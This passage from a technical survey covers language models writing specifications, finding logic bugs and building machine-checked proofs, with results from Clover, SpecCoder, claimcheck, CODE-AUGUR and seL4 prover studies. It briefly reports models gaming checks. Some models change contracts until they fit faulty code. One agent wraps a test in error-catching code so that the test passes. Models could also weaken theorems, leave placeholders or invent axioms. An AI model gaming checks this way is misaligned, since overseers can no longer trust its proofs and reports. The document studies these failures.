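The faulty programs tested this directly. Each model received the requirement and the code, with no warning that the code was wrong. A faithful contract should make verification fail. Wang and colleagues turned the contracts into runtime checks and ran them on up to 40 contest tests each, to see whether they rejected wrong answers and accepted right ones. The three models made 2,709 attempts in total:

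| Result for a faulty program | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contract is not well formed | 979 | 36.1% |
| Contract is faithful, and verification fails | 676 | 25.0% |
| Verification fails, but the contract is also wrong | 368 | 13.6% |
| Verification succeeds because the contract follows the faulty code | 111 | 4.1% |
| Verification succeeds because the contract is too weak | 74 | 2.7% |
| Tests could not settle the matter | 501 | 18.5% |

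The automatic labels are rough and agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample of 150 contracts, but the counts of successful proofs are still informative. When given the requirement and the code, the models wrote contracts that verified in 18.5% of attempts on correct programs and 6.8% on faulty ones, so a successful proof was less than three times as common for correct code. For GPT-5.5 it was about seven times as common, which makes a proof from the stronger model better evidence that the code is correct. However, 27 of the 33 faulty programs that verified with GPT-5.5 had contracts that matched the faulty behaviour.

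Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a two-stage procedure. The model first worked out the contract's conditions from the requirement alone, and only then saw the code and the verifier's messages. After each attempt, another model call judged whether to continue, and it could stop even though the proof had failed. With up to three rounds of repair, the success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.3% on correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% on faulty ones. (Success on a faulty program means a faithful contract that fails verification.)

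On faulty programs, however, the repair rounds reduced GPT-5.5's successes from 256 to 251. If the code is wrong, the proof should fail, and a model that keeps revising may change a good contract until it fits the faulty code.

HoarePrompt, an informal method, was much better than formal procedures at telling correct programs from faulty ones. It has a language model describe in English what holds at each point of a program, then judge whether the program meets its requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. The best formal procedure with the same model recognised only 33% of the correct ones. HoarePrompt can't replace verification because it provides no proof, but it would be a sensible check on a contract that verifies suspiciously easily.

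### Training on faulty programs

Another approach is to train models on examples where the right specification contradicts the code. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) does this with assertions, conditions inside a program that the computer checks as it runs. In its example, a program that merges overlapping intervals must first sort them by starting point. A faulty version sorts by end point, so [10, 20] comes before [1, 100]. An assertion just after the sort requires each starting point to be no greater than the next. It fails on that input, which shows where the program went wrong.

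SpecCoder builds its training data from programs that have at least 31 tests and pass them all. A model makes one-line mutants of each program, and the system keeps those that pass some tests and fail others. A second model then proposes assertions and revises them after seeing the results. The system accepts a set of assertions only if each one holds whenever a correct run reaches it and rejects at least 90% of the mutants that could affect it.

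The training examples include both correct programs and mutants. For a mutant, the target output keeps the faulty code but adds the assertions written for the correct version, so some assertions fail when the program runs. The model therefore sees many cases in which the assertions it should write do not describe what the code does.

The researchers tested three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on 150 contest problems that were not in the training data. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, before and after training.

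| Model size (billions of parameters) | Assertions hold on correct runs | Assertions reject faulty versions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 |
| 14 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 |
| 32 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 |

The gains in rejecting faults are large, but many assertions are still false for correct programs, especially those from the smallest model. The effect on later tasks was more modest. On human-written bugs, the share of programs that the largest model repaired at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 28.3%. Its judgements of whether a program was correct improved more, with their correlation with the truth rising from 0.39 to 0.49. HoarePrompt reached 0.46 but used about 45 times as many tokens.

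These assertions are weaker evidence than a proved contract, but they don't require a prover to succeed before they can expose a fault.

### Checking three descriptions against each other

Clover, a 2023 system by Sun and colleagues, compares code, its English documentation and its contract, on the theory that a mistake in one will usually make it disagree with the others. It checks each of the three pairs in both directions. In one of the six checks, Dafny verifies that the code meets the contract. In each of the other five, GPT-4 sees only one of the three and reconstructs another from it, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, contracts by having Dafny try to prove them equivalent, and documentation by using GPT-4 to judge whether the two texts describe the same behaviour.

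Suppose a function is documented as returning the largest value *m* in an array. From that description, GPT-4 writes a contract with two postconditions: no element exceeds *m*, and some element equals *m*. If the original contract had only the first postcondition, a function could satisfy it by returning any number larger than every element. Dafny would then fail to prove the two contracts equivalent, and Clover would reject the set.

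Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs and made four faulty versions of each, altering the code, contract or documentation so that Dafny still accepted the result. Clover rejected all 240 faulty versions. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct ones, or 52 when each check had ten attempts. The check that reconstructs contracts from English caught many of the faulty versions, because Dafny's equivalence proof is exact. Comparing English descriptions was far less reliable. With ten attempts, it rejected only 13 of the 60 versions with weakened contracts, because GPT-4 often overlooked missing information.

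Clover also found six incorrect programs in an existing collection that people had translated into Dafny by hand. In one, the documentation allowed empty arrays but the precondition excluded them. However, the method needs documentation precise enough to determine a single result for every input, and few real programs have such documentation.

The code, contract and comment can also agree on the wrong behavior. Suppose the faulty Echo comes with the contract at the start of this section and the comment "Returns the first *n* bytes of the pool, or nothing if *n* exceeds its length". Even a perfect set of checks would accept them, because all three agree. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case that all three miss. They expected this to be rare and had not seen it in their experiments. It seems more likely when one model writes all three, or when someone wrote the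 documentation by reading the code.

The analysis of a single check shows the same limit. Let c₀ be the probability that the model's usual translation of one description matches the other even though the two are inconsistent, and let ε be a small allowance for unusual translations that happen to match. The probability of accepting an inconsistent pair is then at most c₀ + (1 − c₀)ε. Running the model more often doesn't reduce c₀, because the model makes the same misreading each time.

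In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. This matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume that the specification describes sorting. It could then miss that a specification requiring only that the output be in order also accepts a program that always returns an empty list.

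The benchmark for claimcheck has 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third are rewrites that change the wording of a specification but keep its meaning, so a system can't score well just by noticing edits. Claimcheck recognised 91.7% of the faithful Dafny contracts and 94.5% of the defective ones, all of which Dafny had verified. Its average was 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model call that saw both texts. The advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge that Amster and colleagues tested, so better models may need claimcheck less. The check still needs a requirement that doesn't come from the code.

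### Specifications with almost no human work

In *Lean Squad* (2026), Don Syme of GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, describes an experiment in which agents study a codebase, decide what to specify, write the specifications and prove theorems in Lean. He calls the human involvement "near-zero". On three real codebases, the agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems, and they found real bugs in a drone autopilot's software.

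The case for working this way is largely economic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that for most software, bugs have had a lower expected cost than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs. That could change if agents write the proofs. Most codebases will also have no specification unless an agent writes one. The autopilot bugs are better evidence for this approach than the number of theorems, because agents that only restated the code would have proved many theorems and found no bugs.

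The objection to inferring specifications from a repository is that nobody has then stated what the software is for. An agent can notice that a function contradicts its comment, or that two parts of a program are inconsistent. But if an autopilot's code, comments and tests all contain the same wrong altitude limit, nothing in the repository shows the error. A proof that the autopilot respects that limit would be correct, and could make people more confident in a dangerous setting.

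Some evidence suggests that people hand over this decision when they can. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examines student projects built with AI agents. The students were supposed to write the specifications, but in most of the projects the agents wrote them. The 27 prompts asking an agent for a specification had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". Students or agents revised only 12% of the specifications after coding began. Professional teams may be more careful than students.

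*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that people could instead leave the proofs to agents and spend their time on the specification. Its example is a 25-line formal specification that a person checks against the intended behaviour. That is realistic for one component, but much less so for the output of Lean Squad. Reading 1,200 theorems at one minute each would take 20 hours, and a minute is not long to decide whether a theorem states the right property. Missing theorems would also be hard to notice.

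Asking the developer questions earlier reduces the reading required. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that build and modify operating systems. The agent that writes the specification studies the request and the existing code, asks the developer about missing or conflicting information, and uses each answer to look for further gaps. The developer has to spend time answering, which Lean Squad avoids, but the answers can include purposes that appear nowhere in the code.

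## Finding security rules that nobody wrote down

None of Echo's specifications ruled out copying every message into a public log, and a developer answering an agent's questions might never think to rule it out. To find such a flaw, someone first has to think of the rule it breaks.

Many tools avoid this problem by looking only for behaviour that is wrong in any program. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for a crash or an illegal memory access. It uses no information about what the program is for, so it would never flag the log. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for flaws of this kind, in which software breaks one of the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how it should work.

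Logic bugs may outnumber the flaws that fuzzers catch. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that NOVA, an automated system from Palo Alto Networks, recorded 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% belonged to the categories that fuzzers handle well. Many of the rest were missing permission checks, meaning the software confirms who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to do what they ask. Palo Alto Networks has not named any of the projects, so outsiders can't check these figures.

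### From a guess to a test

Inferring rules from code is older than language models. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues inferred what programmers must have believed when they wrote their code. A line that reads through a pointer implies that the programmer believed the pointer wasn't null. If a later line tests whether the same pointer is null, the two beliefs conflict and one of the lines is probably a mistake. The method needs no specification, but it works only where the code is inconsistent.

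A language model has more to go on. The name Echo, a comment such as "sends the client's bytes back" and general knowledge of servers all suggest that a reply should depend only on what the client sent. This is the confidentiality property, and it is easy to turn into a test:

```
repeat many times:
    choose a random pool p, and random m and n with m ≤ length(p)
    let q be a copy of p with new random bytes after the first m
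    check that Echo(p, m, n) = Echo(q, m, n)
```

The faulty Echo fails when *m* < *n* ≤ length(*p*), because the reply then includes bytes that differ between the two pools. How quickly the test finds the leak depends on how it chooses *n*. With a pool of 64 bytes and *n* between 0 and 64, about half the attempts expose the leak. If *n* can be any value that fits in a two-byte length field, up to 65,535, only about one attempt in 2,000 does. The model therefore has to choose sensible inputs as well as a sensible rule.

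Programmers call this property-based testing. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that does it for Python packages. The agent reads a function's name, code, type annotations and documentation, then proposes properties and writes tests for them using Hypothesis, a library that generates the inputs. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the property is wrong. If a test passes, it considers whether the test checks anything. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

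Some of the properties came from general knowledge. For instance, samples from the Wald distribution are always positive, but NumPy's generator sometimes returned negative ones, which the researchers traced to a loss of numerical precision. Others came from how operations relate to each other. Cutting a dictionary into slices and reassembling them should give back the original, but a function in an Amazon Web Services library kept returning the first slice. Maintainers accepted fixes for both bugs.

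The agent, running on the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. They used that review to write a scoring rubric, then had the model rank all the reports with it. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% were real and 81% were worth reporting. Reviewing those reports is therefore a good use of time, but these results don't show how many real bugs are among the lower-scoring ones. The project looked for bugs in general, so these rates may not hold for security flaws.

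A test like this can also supply the statement to prove. For example, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that feed generated inputs to a library.

### Twenty-one old logic bugs

The agent for Python packages both guesses the rule and searches for a violation, so its results don't show which step is harder. Anthropic separated the two steps in its December 2026 study of logic bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the benchmark consists of 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026 and have since been fixed by developers. Nine come from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression tool zstd, and one from the compression tool Brotli.

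The model received the unpatched source code. In the blind trials it had to work out what rule the code might break, while in the informed trials the researchers supplied the rule. Each method had three runs per bug, and a bug counted once however many runs found it. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A grader then ran them on the patched and unpatched versions, and the bug counted as rediscovered if the output or return value for any input differed between the two.

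The researchers tested four methods with Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | How it works | Bugs found, rule withheld | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the source code and looks for flaws | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | The model argues in prose that the code obeys a rule, and a step it can't justify points to a bug | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | An engine runs the code on symbols instead of values and solves for an input that breaks the rule | 0 | 13 |
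| Fuzzing | A fuzzer generates inputs, with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs overstates what symbolic execution contributed, because the model found those bugs by reading the source code and the engine confirmed only two. The methods that relied on the model's own reading did best by a wide margin.

The gap between the last two columns is the number of bugs the model could find when given the rule but missed when it had to guess the rule. It missed nine this way with code review and thirteen with informal proof. Proof probably benefits more from being given the rule because a proof can't begin without a statement to prove. The researchers describe "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge.

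However, developers would gain less from writing down their rules in advance than the gap suggests. In the informed trials, the model received the one rule that the code was known to break, so the scores of 20 and 21 are a best case. SQLite must obey many rules, and even if a developer listed them all, the model would still have to find the one that the code breaks.

The scoring rule has weaknesses too. An input that changes the output shows that the model triggered the bug, and the researchers assumed that the model also understood the broken rule. But a lucky hit among 1,000 inputs would count the same. The score also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms each method would produce in practice.

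### Remembering or finding

Models train on public text, which may include reports of these bugs. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it also claimed to remember invented bugs at about the same rate. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs that became public by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven that became public later.

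Nine of the bugs were unfamiliar to every model. The table compares these with the other twelve, using results from blind code review:

| Model | All 21 bugs | The nine unfamiliar bugs | The other twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 of the 21 bugs, according to *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026). Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the twelve familiar bugs and 56% of the nine unfamiliar ones, so memory may have helped it. But Opus 4.5 also did better on the familiar twelve, even though it remembered none of them, so those bugs may simply be easier. Opus 4.5 found none of the unfamiliar bugs and Mythos 5.2 found five, which is the best evidence of real progress. The numbers are small, though, and a model might recognise a bug on seeing the code even if it can't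 recall it when asked.

The benchmark runs also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the four projects. A language model checked these and removed duplicates, which is weaker than human review, but 189 matched bugs that maintainers already knew about or had fixed, so at least about 60% were real. Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

### New bugs in Linux, Rust and Caliptra

Anthropic also used the two best methods on current software. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, and the verifier must reject any program that could do harm there. One bug, present since 2020, involved a rule that certain pointers are never null (zero). Antipov explains that the verifier wrongly applied this rule to a 32-bit comparison. A valid 64-bit address can have all zeros in its lower 32 bits, so the comparison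 can give a result that the verifier's rule excludes. The verifier would then allow a dangerous memory read, which a local user could exploit to gain higher privileges. Maintainers have fixed the bug.

The same method found several dozen violations of type safety in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that takes five lines of code. The program has a two-dimensional array containing an integer in its own block of memory. It takes a reference to one element, and while computing the second index it moves the inner array away and discards it. This frees the integer's memory, but the compiler fails to detect that the reference still points there. Rust is meant to prevent this in code without the keyword "unsafe". The flaw dates from April 2019 and was still open on December 3, 2026.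 Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense.

In both cases the overall rule was already well known. The eBPF verifier must accept only safe programs, and safe Rust must never access freed memory. These searches resemble the informed trials, where informal proof did best. Attempts at machine-checked proof expose bugs in a similar way. But no proof checker verifies an informal proof, so one that seems to succeed guarantees very little.

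Code review found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before running it. An attacker could swap the firmware after the check but before the chip loaded it. The unwritten rule is that the firmware that runs must be the firmware that passed the check. The flaw would remain even if the checking function met a perfect contract, because the swap happens between the check and the load. Code review also found a macOS flaw that let any local user take ownership of system files and gain full control of the computer. Both flaws now have fixes.

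### Writing the rule into the source code

When an agent reads some code and reports no bugs, its verdict may rest on a wrong assumption that nobody can see. CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, makes the agent write its assumptions into the program as assertions, and then has a fuzzer try to break them. The essay *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* explains the idea with a flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library:

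1. A user supplies a file and a pixel format. The library checks that the format's colour model matches the file's, which normally means that both have the same number of channels (such as red, green and blue).
2. If the colour model is a special wildcard value, the check passes without comparing anything. An attacker can then claim 13 channels where the library expects one.
3. The library stores the mismatched numbers, and nothing visibly goes wrong.
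4. Later, another function reads 13 values for each pixel from a buffer meant for a four-byte pixel, and runs past the end.

An agent that reads the check is likely to trust it. A fuzzer is unlikely to produce the whole sequence by chance, and the mismatch in step 3 gives it no signal of progress.

If CODE-AUGUR's agent judges the code safe, it must state why as an assertion, in this case `fmt.channels == cs.channels`. The fuzzer then measures how close each input comes to violating the assertion and keeps the inputs that get closer. When an input violates the assertion, the agent decides whether the code has a bug or the assertion is wrong. If the assertion is wrong, the agent revises it and the fuzzer starts again.

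On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agent systems, including ATLANTIS, which won the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA. CODE-AUGUR also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16.

The assertions stay in the code after the search ends, which helped in GPSD, a program that reads data from satellite-positioning receivers. CODE-AUGUR inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the capacity of an array. The maintainers responded to a buffer overflow by limiting a loop in the one function that had overflowed, and standard memory-error detectors stopped reporting errors. The assertion still failed, because about ten drivers were copying unchecked numbers from the receiver into the same variable. Over the next four months it exposed more incomplete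 fixes, until the developers realised that the array was too small.

These rules are mostly simple, such as limits on array positions and buffer sizes. They might well catch the missing length check in Echo, but a rule about who may read a log is harder to express as a condition at one point in a program. Each rule also covers only a small part of a program, and it's an open question whether many of them can be combined into a guarantee about a whole system.

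A fuzzer can refute a rule that is too strict, but not one that is too weak. If the agent reads the faulty Echo and concludes that the only danger is running past the end of the pool, it will assert *n* ≤ length(pool) after the check. That assertion always holds, so fuzzing will never break it, and Bob still receives Alice's PIN. The system first uses the program's documentation and build files to work out who might attack it and where. If it misses an entry point, it never examines the code behind it.

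### Gaps in written standards

An agent that reads only code is unlikely to find a gap in a written standard, such as the one behind KRACK. *From Reading Specs to Mining Them* (Biswas, 2026) describes a system at Intel that searches the documents instead. Biswas calls what a document leaves unspecified its "negative space".

One example comes from NVMe, the standard for connecting computers to solid-state drives. Its base document is 784 pages long. NVMe divides storage into namespaces, and several controllers can share a drive while each has access to only some of the namespaces. A controller must return one error code if a command refers to a namespace that exists but isn't attached to it, and another if the namespace identifier is invalid. An attacker could therefore try identifiers in order and learn from the error codes which are in use. This passage of the standard also doesn't specify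 what should happen if someone detaches a namespace while commands to it are in progress.

Intel found that simply asking a language model for gaps produced generic advice and invented constraints. Its system instead works in stages:

1. It extracts text, tables and diagrams, zooming in on small labels, and builds a graph of how components, registers and states relate. This lets it connect statements from distant chapters.
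2. For each chapter, a model proposes missing rules, guided by threat scenarios and questions that experts have written for areas such as access control.
3. A second model, the critic, rejects any rule that has no basis in the document, is too vague, or that an engineer could not test.
4. The system searches the rest of the document and labels each surviving rule as covered, partially covered or not covered.

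Biswas reports that in pilots on hardware specifications the system cut the first search for gaps from days to hours, not counting expert review, and found gaps that human reviewers had missed. Experts confirmed "most accepted rules". This is enough to justify using such a system for a first reading, but the account has no counts, error rates or comparison with another method, so it doesn't show how many rules the experts rejected or how many real gaps the system missed. The NVMe rule is an illustration of what the system would generate, not a confirmed flaw. A better test would use older standards whose gaps later led to attacks, although models that have read about those attacks would have an advantage.

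### When the developers never intended the rule

An inferred rule can be sensible but wrong. The agent for Python packages inferred that a function called `easter()` should always return a Sunday, and found years for which it didn't. The function was using the Julian calendar, in which those dates are Sundays, but Python calculates the day of the week from the modern one. The maintainers replied that this was the intended behaviour. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide what the right property is.

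Sometimes the rule is right and another part of the program already enforces it. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that warned an app would crash if a product was missing. A second reviewer looked at another file and saw that the app already handled missing products, which was grounds to drop the warning. Similarly, a function with no permission check may be safe if every caller checks permissions first.

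GitHub also filters findings by having several reviewers vote, but voting can discard a real bug that only one reviewer notices. This is a particular problem for unwritten rules, where success may depend on a single run happening to produce the right rule. Voting also does little against a misreading that all the reviewers share, as they might with Easter.

Even a careful project can receive mostly false alarms, especially if others have already searched its code. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The curl developers rejected four and gave the fifth their lowest severity rating. Other AI tools had already helped them remove two or three hundred bugs, so there may have been few left to find. Across the wider Mythos project,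 experts downgraded 88% of the vulnerabilities that the model had rated critical.

Most of the work therefore falls on the people who check the reports. In a study by the security company Forescout, automated analysis of networking software took about 10 hours and produced 312 candidates. Validating them took about 80 more hours and confirmed 99. In the Rust case, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, asked experienced Rust developers to verify the counterexample before he filed it. He is holding back other candidates until someone has checked them, to avoid flooding the maintainers with poor reports.

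## How a language model builds a proof

A rule that passes testing may still fail on an input that nobody tried. A guarantee requires a formal statement of the rule and a proof. Once the statement is written, it stays fixed, and the language model's task is to find a proof that the checker accepts.

### The loop

A proof in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle is a list of commands called tactics. At each point the proof assistant displays the proof state, which consists of the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. Each tactic changes the state, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Most AI provers use some version of this loop:

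```
script := empty;  message := none
repeat until the budget runs out:
    state    := goals and facts after running script
    hints    := earlier lemmas that look relevant to state
    proposal := model(state, hints, message)
    result   := checker(script + proposal)
    if result is an error:    message := the error
                              cut script back to an earlier step if needed
    else if no goals remain:  return script + proposal
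    else:                     script := script + proposal
```

A model can propose one tactic or a whole proof. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the verification of a C program. Every array element before position *i* fits in a signed 32-bit integer, and so does element *i*. The goal is to show that element *j* fits, where *j* ≤ *i*.

1. The model applies the fact about earlier elements to *j*. Rocq then asks for a proof that *j* < *i*, which fails because the model knows only that *j* ≤ *i*.
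2. The model goes back and splits the proof into two cases, *j* < *i* and *j* = *i*. The fact about earlier elements settles the case *j* < *i*.
3. If *j* = *i*, the goal is that element *i* lies between −2147483648 and 2147483647. The model tries a tactic that looks for an identical known fact. This fails because the known fact uses a defined name, `is_sint32`, instead of the two bounds.
4. The model looks up the definition, replaces the name with the bounds, and finishes with a tactic for integer arithmetic.

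An earlier system, AutoRocq, found the same two cases but never replaced the name with its definition, and it ran out of budget. Afonso and colleagues compared the two systems, both using GPT-6 Sol, on 200 lemmas from C programs in a verification competition and 80 from Linux kernel functions. ProofCoder proved 60% of each set, at an average cost of $0.08 per lemma for the competition programs and $0.18 for the kernel functions. AutoRocq proved about 47% of each set and cost about twice as much. Nobody knows how many of the lemmas are provable, so 60% may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

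ProofCoder proves many more lemmas because it keeps the good part of a failed attempt. When the researchers made it start again after every error, it proved 81 of the 200 competition lemmas instead of 120, and 24 of the 80 kernel lemmas instead of 48.

The process is similar for SMT-based verifiers such as Verus and Dafny, but the model adds annotations instead of tactics. Suppose it tries to verify the correct Echo using the invariant out = pool[0..i] and omits *i* ≤ *m*. The verifier rejects the proof because it can derive only *i* ≥ *m* when Echo's loop ends, and the postcondition requires *i* = *m*. The model adds the missing condition, and the proof succeeds.

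### Why a wrong proof does little harm

When a language model writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, and only the time and money spent on the attempt are lost. Faulty code, by contrast, reaches users if nobody notices the fault. A system can therefore make hundreds of guesses at a theorem and keep one that the checker accepts, without anyone having to trust the model or understand how it found the proof.

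This holds only if the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of a false statement, and the statement being proved is the right one. A valid proof that the faulty Echo is memory-safe would still leave Alice's PIN exposed. The model must also be unable to cheat, for example by weakening the theorem, leaving a placeholder instead of a proof, or inventing an axiom. ProofCoder prevents the model from editing the theorem and forbids placeholders.

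### Finding lemmas and splitting goals

In a large project, most proofs depend on lemmas that someone proved earlier, and a model that hasn't seen their names tends to guess them. He et al. examined millions of steps that their seL4 prover tried on 241 theorems it failed to prove. Of the steps that Isabelle rejected, 61% referred to a lemma, tactic or constant that didn't exist. Another 18% were well formed but didn't fit the goal.

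Retrieval reduces this guessing by searching the project for relevant material and adding it to the model's prompt. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) searches by the structure of proof goals rather than by matching words, which is cruder. Given a new goal, it looks for similar ones among 72,749 intermediate proof states from seL4, each stored with the tactics that completed the proof from there.

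One test theorem states that a call to the kernel preserves its invariants. PROMISE found a lemma with a nearly identical statement and a two-line proof, and the model adapted that proof. A system that matched keywords found a lemma with similar wording but a much more complicated proof, and the model kept producing broken versions of that proof until the budget ran out. PROMISE removes the lemma names from its examples so that the model copies only the structure of the argument, and a separate search supplies the names of lemmas that exist.

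Lemmas in working projects often have no comments to search, so *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a short description of each lemma from its formal statement, then searches the descriptions. It also follows references up to three steps from the target function, so the model sees the definitions it needs without reading the entire repository.

Sometimes a proof needs a lemma that no one has stated yet. For example, to show that a server never leaks data over any number of requests, a person might first prove a lemma about one request and then extend it by induction. Each step is easier than proving the whole result at once. Choosing the lemma is the difficult part, because a bad choice may be false, or true but useless for the larger proof.

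### Searching and calling automatic solvers

A prover can also explore several lines of argument at once. The system by He et al. builds a tree with the theorem at its root, where each step that Isabelle accepts leads to a new proof state. In each round it selects up to five promising states. A small fine-tuned model proposes 128 next steps for each, and the system runs them all. If a step refers to a lemma that doesn't exist, the system tries real lemmas with similar names.

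The system ranks a state by how likely the model considered the steps leading to it:

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to step *t*, and *L* is the number of steps. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so without dividing by *L* the score would favour short proofs.

Much of the saving comes from recognising states that can't lead to a proof because they have a counterexample. Isabelle includes tools that look for counterexamples. He et al. give the example of a theorem about adding signed numbers without overflow, for which the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to states that the system already had, and 52.3% of the remaining states had a counterexample, which left about 2,250 worth exploring.

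For small goals, a language model is often unnecessary. Sledgehammer, a tool in Isabelle, selects lemmas that look relevant, sends the goal to several automatic solvers, and turns any proof they find into one that Isabelle checks. It proved 40.3% of He and colleagues' test theorems by itself. Running it at every step would be too slow, so their system uses it only when the search fails, on the 16 best states. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a simpler system that tries Sledgehammer whenever the model's proof fails and asks the model again only if Sledgehammer fails too.

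A study by He and colleagues measured what each part contributes on a random sample of 200 seL4 theorems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model, proved 5.5% alone, 12.5% with tree search, 33% when retrieval was added, and 52% when Sledgehammer was added too. Their system, which replaces DeepSeek with a much smaller model fine-tuned on seL4 proofs, reached 70%. The largest gains came from giving the model or the solvers access to the project's own lemmas.

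### From Baldur to coding agents

Baldur, a 2023 system by First, Rabe and colleagues, was an early sign that a model could write a whole proof at once. If Isabelle rejected the proof, a model could use the error message to try to fix it. Baldur proved 47.9% of the theorems in its benchmark by itself. Together with Thor, an older system that combined a language model with Sledgehammer, it proved 65.7%.

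Since then, models have improved, and researchers have given them more control. In Baldur's time, a surrounding program decided what the model saw and when it tried again. A coding agent such as Claude Code opens files, looks up definitions, runs the checker and decides when to abandon an approach. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a formal-methods expert was surprised by how many complex proof steps Claude Code could complete alone, although it still needed the expert as a "project manager" to guide the whole effort.

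### Proving seL4's theorems again

In three experiments from 2026, researchers removed the human-written proofs from seL4 theorems and asked AI systems to replace them. The system in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes each proof in one pass and explains every step. Isabelle checks the proof only after it is finished. A theorem counts as proved if Isabelle accepts any of up to 256 attempts.

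| Experiment | Model | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on other seL4 proofs | Two random samples and three separate parts of the project | 77.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on other seL4 proofs | All 660 in one important file from each of ten parts of the project | 51.7% |
| Ahn and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, not fine-tuned | 223 at three levels of difficulty | 53.8% |
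| Ahn and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, not fine-tuned | The 200 at the two easier levels | 62.5% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the models were given different theorems and different help. He and colleagues' figure is also slightly uncertain, since the 2,167 proofs and 692 failures they report give 75.8%. The models are small or old, so the table doesn't show what a leading 2026 model could do. However, organisations that can't send their code to an outside provider can run small models on their own computers.

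Success falls quickly as proofs get longer. The system built by He and colleagues proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test sets, which is a better measure of the labour saved than 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues' 341 successful proofs average about two steps. In Ahn and colleagues' test, the Qwen model proved 77 of the 100 easiest theorems, 36 of the 100 at the middle level and 7 of the 23 hardest.

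Access to the right lemmas matters as much. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 105 theorems about the kernel's invariants:

| Version of the model | Proved, of 105 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 |
| Given the relevant definitions and lemmas | 6 |
| Trained on seL4 proofs with explanations | 24 |
| Both | 57 |

The researchers took the definitions and lemmas from the human proof of each theorem, so the model did not have to find them. Someone proving a new theorem would have no such proof to take them from and would get less help. The system built by He and colleagues did not have this advantage, but it still did better on theorems that resembled its training data. It proved 89.0% of a random test sample and 69.8% of theorems from three parts of the project that it had never seen.

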